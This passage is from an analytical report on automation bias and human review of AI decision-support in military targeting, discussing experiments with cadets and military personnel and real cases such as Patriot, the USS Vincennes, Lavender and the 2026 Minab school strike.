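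Participants then completed ten harder rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After they answered, a "team member" usually offered its own identification, and they could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether this team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right. Because participants answered before seeing the advice, the researchers could distinguish those who changed their minds from those who already agreed, which wasn't possible in the mammography experiment.

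Horowitz and Kahn also measured each person's background in AI: how much they had heard about it, whether they had used it or could program, and how they did on two quiz questions. They then estimated how likely people were to change their answers after getting advice from an AI.

| Measure of AI background | Chance of switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
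| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI relied on it more than those who knew nothing or knew a lot. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make an analyst more likely to over-rely on it.

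But the table counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so people at the peak may have accepted more good advice as well as more bad. A separate analysis gives some support to the idea that knowledge improves judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased. However, few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 got both quiz questions fully right.

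A bigger problem is that most participants could hardly do the task. They identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would average 2.5. A person who is guessing can reasonably take advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. Participants who could do the task relied on AI less. Those with a perfect practice score switched their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice aircraft wrong. The exception was advice from a well-trained human analyst, which participants followed about 24 percent of the time however well they had done in practice.

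Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the fairly junior personnel who would identify aircraft in real life. They were able to test this assumption in the West Point experiment.

### Cadets at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measures reliance on AI using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide to the aircraft's features.

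| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted chance of switching to a wrong AI answer when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second and third rows both show how often people followed wrong advice from the AI, but they use different denominators. The second row includes rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The third row includes only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. It is more useful to a commander who wants to know how often a reviewer will go along with a mistake. For cadets, the estimate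 is about one time in 12, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

The real difference between the groups may be larger, because the cadets probably started with the right answer more often. Wrong advice would then have contradicted them more often and given them more chances to switch to a wrong one.

The aversion rates appear to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues counted a round as aversion if the AI was right and the participant didn't switch. Their totals, 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public, are close to the number of easier rounds in which one would expect participants to get any AI advice (about 524 and 1,560). The rates, nearly half of all rounds in both groups, therefore probably overstate how often participants rejected correct advice.

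By a rough calculation, about 200 of the 229 cases of "aversion" may have been cadets agreeing with the AI. This assumes that the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds and that the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice. They would then have already been right in about 199 of the 258 rounds where the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. They still conclude that the cadets' training did nothing to reduce aversion, which is a stronger claim than these figures can support.

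The cadets switched at almost the same rate for AI advice (6.5 percent) as for human advice (6.1 percent). They switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when they were told it was still in training (4.6 percent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, and in general it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system. But in this experiment the researchers set at random whether the advice was right, so the description did not predict accuracy. Cadets who relied on it were trusting an assurance they could not check. A targeting cell might do the same if a headquarters or a supplier told it that the software was fully tested.

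### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but say they can't prove it. All West Point cadets learn about AI, and they scored well above the public on every measure of AI background. They were also more cautious about AI. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

The adjusted comparison gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI protected them. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for AI background, and AI background didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. Practice scores didn't predict it either, which is surprising if skill at the task protects people. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, since someone who guessed would have a 50% chance of getting at least three right.

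Other differences might explain the result. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had had many more chances to see AI make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues think the comparison is still fair, because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowing about technology. The public sample came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy. The cadets were also volunteers. Of the 529 invited, 236 completed the survey, for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course marks, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest.

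The result suggests that people with military training can resist wrong advice, but the participants were students with no career in targeting. Their success is weak evidence that an army needs good training more than it needs to retain experienced specialists, because the task used three visual cues that anyone can learn in a few minutes. Working out whether a fuel depot still supplies an enemy brigade takes knowledge that no practice round could provide.

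The experiment also tested only whether participants would follow wrong advice. The round ended when no advice came, so the results don't show how often cadets would miss something the AI had failed to flag.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest military study resembles the work of a targeting cell more closely. Yahli Shereshevsky, a specialist in the law of war at the University of Haifa, conducted it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross and published it as *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. They built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

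*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises the results. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. This difference was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

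The paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the added information "explainable AI" and reports that it led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. A reader who commented on the post says the information was three points of source data for each strike. If that is accurate, the explanation was much closer to an intelligence summary than to an account of how the algorithm works. A targeting cell could probably supply similar information for a fuel depot, such as a recent image, an intercepted message and a report from someone in the town.

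Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of these effects. A fall in approvals from 80 to 78 percent would show that the source of the information has some influence, but a fall from 80 to 40 percent would mean that commanders were getting much less use out of the software than they expected.

It is also unclear whether the reluctance was a mistake. The researchers call it algorithm aversion, but they compared participants' willingness to act on software with their willingness to act on people. If participants had good reason to think the software was less reliable than an intelligence officer, approving fewer of its strikes would be sensible, especially when a strike was likely to kill many civilians and an error would do the most harm.

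For the same reason, finding no automation bias in this comparison doesn't show that participants checked the recommendations well. Suppose 70 of every 100 proposed strikes are sound, whether they come from officers or software, and personnel approve 90 of every 100 from officers and 80 of every 100 from software. They are warier of the software, but they still approve at least 10 unsound strikes on its advice. Being more cautious with AI than with people is a fairly low standard, because personnel can also trust people too readily. The team that killed Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul did so with a human interpretation of the video.

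The result for explanations is also ambiguous. More detail raised approval of the software's strikes to the level for human intelligence. This is an improvement if the extra approvals were for sound strikes, but it would be harmful if the detail also made unsound strikes more convincing. Something similar happened to the dermatology doctors who gave up right answers when a model's sources seemed to support its wrong one. To find out, an experiment would have to include recommendations known to be wrong and measure separately how often people approved them with and without the detail.

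Unjustified aversion can be dangerous too. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

### Trainee gunners in Australia

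In an Australian experiment, AI advice had no measurable effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers from the army, navy and air force in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission in an area where some civilians carried guns. They were allowed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

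The trainees watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. In one set of clips, the person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and labels, correct or incorrect, like those of real object-recognition software.

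Neither the presence of the labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. In the cabin clips, trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the person was carrying a camera instead of a rifle. A wrong decision in the camera clips meant shooting someone who posed no threat. If Dobos and colleagues used a standard logistic model, their estimates imply that, in the clearer footage, trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person had a rifle and about 29 percent of the time when the person had a camera.

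The trainees made many mistakes that a correct label might have prevented. They needed help with these clips but don't seem to have used the labels.

Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations. Their warning that labels could be wrong may have led some trainees to disregard the labels completely. People also tend to trust what they see for themselves over second-hand information, particularly when the stakes are high. The first explanation should worry anyone designing a course on the limits of AI, but the experiment can't confirm it because every trainee received the warning.

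The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. If trainees would otherwise get a decision right half the time, correct labels could raise that to about 60 percent or lower it to about 40, and either change would be within the margin of error for the clearer cabin clips.

Unlike a gunner who can see a person's hands, analysts in a targeting cell get most of their information about a site second-hand and can't check it by looking for themselves. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty, with advice from a robot, and found that they trusted the advice too much. The two studies differ in many ways, but together they suggest that people may rely on AI more when they can't judge the evidence for themselves.

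### The fear of rubber-stamping

Many legal scholars expect human approval of AI targeting to become a formality. Dorsey and Bo, for example, warn that cognitive bias and speed can distort oversight. Shereshevsky objects that writers on the subject often assume automation bias without evidence, and repeat the assumption so much that it "risks becoming conventional wisdom". Shereshevsky adds that they tend to overlook research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

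The experiments support Shereshevsky on the narrow point, since none of the three military groups simply deferred to the software. Anyone who argues that human review is worthless because soldiers inevitably obey computers has to explain these results.

But several features of the experiments would make people more careful than they might be at work. One is that the advice was often wrong, about half the time in the aircraft task and apparently about as often in the labels on the Australian clips. Someone who could identify the aircraft would soon notice that the adviser was unreliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Military software that is right 95 percent of the time may therefore produce more bias than an experimental adviser that is right half the time,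 even in the same people.

The workload was also very small. The typical cadet identified ten aircraft and finished the whole survey, including the questions about AI, in 12 minutes. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran in 2026, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Many people will have shared that work, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets in advance. Still, a reviewer in such a campaign has to stay alert for much longer than anyone in these experiments.

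Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are studying their decisions, so they may check more carefully or avoid approving a strike that would look bad. They can reject a good target without anyone dying as a result, whereas an officer whose troops are under fire from an enemy brigade has a strong reason to approve a strike on its depot.

This may be why the Israeli experiment's findings look so different from reports, summarised in *AI at War* by the Canadian think tank CIGI, that Israeli personnel often approved targets in Gaza in under 20 seconds. Both could be accurate, since a person may distrust software when asked to consider one strike carefully but still approve its recommendations quickly when hundreds are waiting and superiors expect them to move on.

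Kahn and colleagues identify a related cause that their own experiment couldn't detect. If standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, staff who obey will approve bad targets even if they aren't biased. The error then lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory, because a survey of individuals leaves out the organisation.

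Even if commanders are reluctant to follow AI, the number of strikes might not fall. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. If commanders approved 90 percent of the human-led targets and only 45 percent of the AI-generated ones, they would still approve about 8,200 AI-generated targets a year, compared with 90 from the human-led process. This concerns him because armed forces have often attacked less than the law allows, partly because they lacked the capacity. He stresses that this part of his argument is theoretical, but it shows why a low approval rate isn't enough to establish that human judgement is limiting what the software does.

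### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares certified targeting specialists with novices. The West Point experiment compared cadets with civilians, the Israeli one compared software with intelligence officers as sources, and the Australian one compared different labels. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other services, and mid- and late-career officers, who may be more or less prone to these errors than cadets.

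Specialists might resist wrong advice better, as experienced radiologists did, but they might also reject more good advice because they have more confidence in their own methods. The aircraft experiments hint at both. People who did well in practice were less inclined to follow the AI, but the experiments don't show how much good advice they rejected as a result.

The Israeli replica would be a better starting point for testing the effect of experience than repeating the aircraft task with veterans. Everything needed to identify the aircraft is on the screen, so a veteran's knowledge of how an enemy moves its fuel would be useless, and veterans might perform much the same as less experienced participants. Researchers could give certified specialists and newly qualified analysts the same target files, with recommendations that were nearly all correct and a few planted errors, such as a depot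 that the brigade had left a month earlier. Both groups would need to be able to request further images and reports, because knowing what to ask for may be a large part of what experience adds. The researchers would then count both the good targets each group rejected and the bad ones it approved.

Researchers would need the armed forces' help to include collateral damage estimates, because the US weapons tables are classified. Even with that help, a single session couldn't test for deskilling.

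## What happened when automated tools were used in real operations?

The experiments left out much of what makes targeting hard, such as deadlines, pressure from superiors and enemy fire. Real operations include these, but they are harder to learn from. Nobody plants errors in the advice to see who catches them, and the operations that become well known are mostly disasters, which can show how human review fails but not how often.

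The cases below involve two air-defence systems, an Israeli system that flagged people as suspected militants, and the US campaign against Iran in 2026. Each case examines what the system advised, who reviewed its advice, and whether the reviewers had the skill, information, time and authority to stop a mistake. Poor training is a well-documented cause in only one case, that of the Patriot missile crews in 2003. Before the US bombed a school in the Iranian town of Minab during the Iran campaign, an analyst had noticed that the site had changed, but had recorded this in a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

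### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software can classify each one as friendly, unknown or hostile. In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires by itself unless a person stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that a review two years later by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures. The board concluded that Patriot's displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy did not suit the mission.

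The Army preferred to run Patriot in automatic mode because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made that mode the default. Automatic mode is reasonable against a ballistic missile, which leaves very little time for a decision, but much more dangerous when friendly aircraft are overhead. Critics faulted the crews' training for using rote drills when it should have exercised their judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it without question.

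In some of the friendly-fire incidents, however, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person made the formal decision by confirming the attack on a wrongly identified track. One researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is, in practice, fully automatic.

The crews had the authority to hold fire, but they lacked time and apparently information. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports the board's finding that crews couldn't challenge the sensor readings once events no longer matched the assumptions built into Patriot. A better-trained crew might have doubted the label on the Tornado but still had trouble checking it.

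The Patriot missile system is the best evidence from real operations that skill matters, but the value of that skill depends on what operators have practised. Fifteen years of rote drills would have trained an operator to trust the system. Keeping such operators in their posts would have done little good unless the Army also changed what they practised.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

Fifteen years earlier, the Navy crew of the USS Vincennes had made the opposite mistake. The ship was one of the first with Aegis, an air-defence system that can do almost everything Patriot can. The Navy ran Aegis very differently, with several qualified sailors working to identify each radar track. They could do this by hand even when the software was in an automatic mode.

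A 1991 Navy training manual also warned that the device used to request an aircraft's identification might be faulty. If time was short and no correct reply came, crews were to assume that the aircraft was an enemy. The manual came out three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it can't explain what the crew did, but it suggests how the Navy thought about the system.

In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian ships when Iran Air Flight 655 took off. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The Vincennes's Aegis combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

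The crew had training, authority and the right information on their screens, but they were in the middle of a battle and expecting an attack. Kahn and colleagues conclude that even people trained to be sceptical of a system can misread it under extreme stress.

The Patriot crews trusted a wrong identification and the Vincennes crew disregarded a correct one, and both groups killed people they should have protected. Teaching staff to distrust software in order to prevent automation bias could therefore lead to errors like the Vincennes crew's. Two disasters are too few to show whether the Army's approach or the Navy's is safer overall, and both systems have also worked well for decades.

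### Lavender in Gaza

Air-defence crews identify an object that is already approaching them. Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza, by contrast flagged people as suspected militants, so it helped determine whom the military would look for.

Kane and Chaudhry summarise the best-known figures, which come from an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. The investigation reported that Lavender flagged some 37,000 people, that officers put its error rate at about 10 percent, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

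If the first two figures are right, about 3,700 of the people on the list were not militants. The third means that one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or 20 people in a little over 10 hours each. If those 20 people had spent an hour on each name and worked 12 hours a day, they would have needed about five months.

In twenty seconds, a reviewer can read a short summary and perhaps look at a photograph, but can't find a second source, ask a colleague who knows the neighbourhood, or work out why the software chose this person. An expert would therefore have had little chance to use their knowledge. A reviewer who approved every name would also have been right nine times out of ten, often enough to make careful checking seem unnecessary.

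It is unclear whether the 20-second reviews were the only human check or came at the end of a long process in which other people had examined the evidence, which would make them less alarming. The figures also don't show how many of the flagged people Israeli forces attacked or how experienced the reviewers were. Lavender is thus a plausible example of review with too little time, but it offers almost no evidence about whether more skilled reviewers would have done better.

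### AI in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Throughout, staff used the Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's language model Claude.

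Reports differ on how much of the target selection the software did. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One (2026) cautions against treating Claude as the centre of the operation, since it is one part of Maven.

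The 1,000 figure is the number of targets struck, so it doesn't show how many of them AI found. At least one, the school in Minab, was already in an intelligence database.

The Decoder also relays a Guardian report that Maven recommends weapons, taking into account stock levels and past performance against similar targets, and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. That goes well beyond ranking the aircraft that could reach a target. If the report is right, weaponeers may already be losing some of the practice that Maven seemed to leave them in CSIS's account.

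The only public accuracy figures predate the war. In 2024 evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the gap may have closed or reversed. Kane and Chaudhry, who want more independent testing by the Pentagon, argue that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct during the campaign. Without that number, the speed of the campaign shows that the software was productive, but not whether people reviewed its output well.

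### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school while teachers, who had heard that the war had started, were sending the pupils home. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children no older than 13.

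The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to withhold the military's findings until after the elections. Most of what follows therefore comes from anonymous officials, and the final report may change some of it.

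The building had once been part of the base. Between 2013 and 2016, it was fenced off, the nearby watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. Play areas and a sports field were added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target, and that officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

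An old entry can stay in such a database for a long time. A former senior defense official says in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialised analysts designate buildings years in advance, with several layers of oversight. An entry may then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. Iran's navy had also been a lower priority for the agency than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea.

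Staff had several chances to catch the error. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators did not yet know why no one had caught the error this way. The changes to the site were about nine years old, so any image that met the 90-day rule for collateral damage estimates should have shown them. Investigators later found that outdated imagery contributed to the strike, but officials have not published which images staff used or who examined them.

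The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), is based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. It reports that one analyst did notice the changes and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. A letter to the defense secretary published by Senator Kaine's office states that the school continued to pass revalidation as a military target.

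Senior officials may also have received a more general warning that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date. Three sources told CNN that the officials received this warning in messages shortly before the attack, according to Common Dreams. Commanders went ahead anyway, reportedly for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts had been unable to update all the information.

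A collateral damage estimate would probably not have helped. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. As in Kabul in 2021, the mistake came before any calculation of collateral damage. The school was labelled as a military target, so even a correctly calculated estimate would have left out the children inside.

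### What part did AI play?

Early accounts of the deadly school strike in Iran largely blamed people rather than AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human mistake. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the people who study satellite images and build target lists, and Semafor described the error as one that AI would be unlikely to make.

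By September, officials involved in the investigation were giving a different emphasis, telling the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven. They said these staff had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence on a target. The officials did not know why the staff had expected this.

These accounts can be reconciled. The school was already misclassified in the data that staff fed into Maven, so the sources don't establish that Maven mislabelled it. The site then became one of the recommended targets for the first day. According to the September account, some people also took the absence of a warning as reassurance, which is automation bias by omission. Software can contribute to a mistake in this way even when it works as its makers intended.

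Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This may correctly describe its contract, but it also confirms the danger, because some users believed the software was performing a check that Palantir did not consider part of its job.

A person familiar with the work said Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these functions had already caught some anomalies. If they work, they are an improvement, because software could check thousands of old entries that no team has time to reread. But they also give staff more reason to assume that an unflagged target is sound.

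Staff cuts are another possible cause. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and no member of a civilian harm team reviewed the school before the strike. The officials attributed the missing review to both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. It remains unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site, so the lack of a review is not an established cause of the deaths.

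The UN mission judged the failure more harshly than American officials have. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that it found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In the mission's view, the failure to update the databases and confirm that the building was a military objective went beyond negligence. The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and video, but it is not a court, and the US government rejected its report.

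The same kind of mistake happened long before Maven. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the target. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin. Armed forces that want to keep expertise should therefore consider the people who maintain the records as well as those who review the final target list.

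### How much time did each target get?

The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the White House's demand for an overwhelming first assault had compressed the time for finalising targets. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in past conflicts, and Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. Neither fact reveals how long anyone spent checking a particular target, but a simple calculation gives an idea of what different speeds would allow:

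minutes per target = people on duty × 1,440 ÷ targets per day

There are 1,440 minutes in a day. The table assumes that staff work 12-hour shifts, so half are on duty at any time, and that each target goes to one reviewer with no other duties. The staff sizes are assumptions. Twenty is the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell in its exercises with Maven, and 200 is an arbitrary larger number. The last column is for a single post, such as a commander or lawyer, that is staffed day and night and that every target must pass through.

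| Pace | 20 reviewers | 200 reviewers | One final approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 targets a day (the average over the first 38 days) | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 targets a day (the first 24 hours) | 14 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 targets a day (the pace Project Maven now claims) | 3 minutes | 29 minutes | 17 seconds |

Hiring more reviewers gives each of them more time per target, but the final approver gets no more time. At 5,000 targets a day, that person would have slightly less time for each than the disputed 20 seconds in Gaza. An armed force could avoid this by letting more people approve strikes, but that would move decisions to more junior officers. Otherwise, the approver has to trust whoever checked the target earlier.

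These figures aren't estimates of what happened in the Iran war. Planners will have prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. If 20 reviewers had spent ten days on the first 1,000 targets, they would have had about 2 hours and 24 minutes per target. But several specialists normally handle a target in turn. If three of the 20 had to check each target on the day, each person would have less than 5 minutes per target instead of 14.

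Even 14 minutes might have been enough to save the school, because a reviewer with a recent satellite image could have seen a sports field, separate entrances and a wall between the building and the base. Finding the analyst's 2019 note in an unconnected system would have taken much longer, unless the reviewer already knew it existed. The shortage of time probably made the mistake harder to catch, but it doesn't fully explain the mistake, because someone also had to be assigned to take a fresh look at the building.

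If Maven prepares a target list in minutes that used to take hours, a commander can give the saved time to the people checking the list or use it to strike more targets. In February, the order to strike hard and early seems to have favoured more strikes.

### Would more experienced reviewers have helped?

The answer depends on what the reviewers lacked, and it differs a good deal from case to case.

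| Case | What the reviewers seem to have lacked | What more experience might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Practice in judgement, and a way to check the sensors | A good deal, if it had included practice in doubting the system |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Calm enough conditions to read correct data correctly | Uncertain, because a trained crew made the mistake |
| Lavender in Gaza | Time, if the disputed figure of 20 seconds is right | Little at that speed |
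| Minab, 2026 | Current information, and a check that reached the decision in time | Something, if experienced staff had examined the site and could delay the strike |

How much an analyst's experience mattered at Minab depends largely on how hard the school was to recognise. Semafor describes the changes in the satellite images as subtle. If so, an experienced imagery analyst might have seen what a newcomer would miss. But the Los Angeles Times describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, and the UN mission pointed to murals, school signs and playgrounds. These details suggest that a careful novice with a recent image could have raised the alarm, and that having someone look mattered more than how experienced that person was.

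Experience could still have helped in less obvious ways. Someone who had built target lists by hand would probably know that old entries become outdated, and might have asked first for the date of the intelligence. They might also have been less inclined to assume that Maven was checking it. This is a reasonable guess, but it can't be tested because the officials have not described how experienced the Central Command staff were.

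The 2019 note is evidence that keeping specialists is not enough. A military analyst had the skill to see that the site had changed, and the military had seven years to act on it. But the people choosing targets could not use the analyst's knowledge because it was recorded in the wrong system. Keeping that analyst until 2026 would have helped only if someone had asked them about Minab or if they had happened to review the target again.

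The warnings that CNN reported apparently reached people with the power to act. If the account is right, more specialists might only have produced more warnings for commanders to bypass. But a warning that a whole list is out of date is easy to set aside, because it doesn't identify any target to remove and heeding it could mean delaying the war. With enough time, a specialist could have reported that one particular building was a school, and a commander seems much less likely to have ignored that.

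## Are armed forces keeping the expertise?

Specialists can catch a mistake like the one at Minab only if the military still employs them. Since 2025, the US military has cut most of the staff it hired to protect civilians. It publishes almost nothing about how many targeting specialists it has, so outsiders can't tell whether it is losing them too.

### Belgrade and the 1990s

US forces have let their targeting expertise decline before. They shrank after the 1991 Gulf War, and the Air Force stopped treating targeting as a separate career for its intelligence officers and relied more on generalists. There seems to be no public count of the specialists who left.

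The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade came eight years after that war. A CIA officer had the street address of a Yugoslav arms agency but not its coordinates, and estimated them from house numbers on nearby streets. Soldiers use similar methods to navigate by map, but these methods are far too imprecise for aiming a bomb. The estimated coordinates were those of the embassy, a few hundred metres from the agency. Military databases still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996, so the check against protected sites did not reveal the error.

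CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the method of locating the target had failed, the databases were outdated, and the review process had caught neither mistake. He blamed the overstretched workforce only for the state of the databases. One intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues beforehand, but the strike went ahead.

Anyone trained in locating targets should have known that house numbers were not good enough for the task. But Tenet did not blame the decline in military targeting staff, and the CIA, which proposed this target, did not normally propose targets. The Belgrade bombing is therefore good evidence that untrained people make serious targeting errors, but weaker evidence that the staff cuts of the 1990s caused this error.

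Rebuilding this expertise took about a decade. By 2009, the Air Force had a dedicated targeting centre in Virginia, and the Joint Chiefs had set out how people who estimate collateral damage should be trained and certified.

### Two kinds of staff

The best public evidence about staffing today concerns teams that work on civilian harm, whose job is separate from that of targeting specialists. The Pentagon began its civilian harm mitigation and response (CHMR) programme in 2022, after press investigations of botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. According to Just Security, the programme's teams at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region, include people who study the civilian environment and people who assess harm after a strike.

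The two groups do work together. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes how Central Command brought CHMR analysts into the targeting process for one operation. It also describes how the centre, which is the programme's hub for training and research, sent a senior Army targeting technician to help two corps with their exercises.

Cuts to CHMR can therefore remove a check on targets, but they aren't evidence that the military has lost target analysts or estimators. A command could dismiss its whole CHMR team and still keep every weaponeer.

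### What the inspector general found

The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG, 2026) published its evaluation of the programme in May. The Pentagon's 2022 plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025.

By February 2025, the Pentagon had issued a department-wide policy, updated its doctrine, hired dedicated staff and opened the centre. The Army had restarted a school for red teams, groups whose job is to argue against a plan. One purpose of red teams under the action plan was to prevent mistakes in identifying targets, like the one in the 2021 Kabul strike.

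DoD OIG rated seven objectives "mostly complete" at that point and four "partially complete", although its appendix gives six and five. These ratings were generous because an action counted as mostly complete if more than half of the organisations responsible had finished it or were on track to, even if late. An objective counted as mostly complete if more than half of its actions were complete or mostly complete. If every action involved the same number of organisations, an objective could be rated mostly complete with just over a quarter of the work finished or on track.

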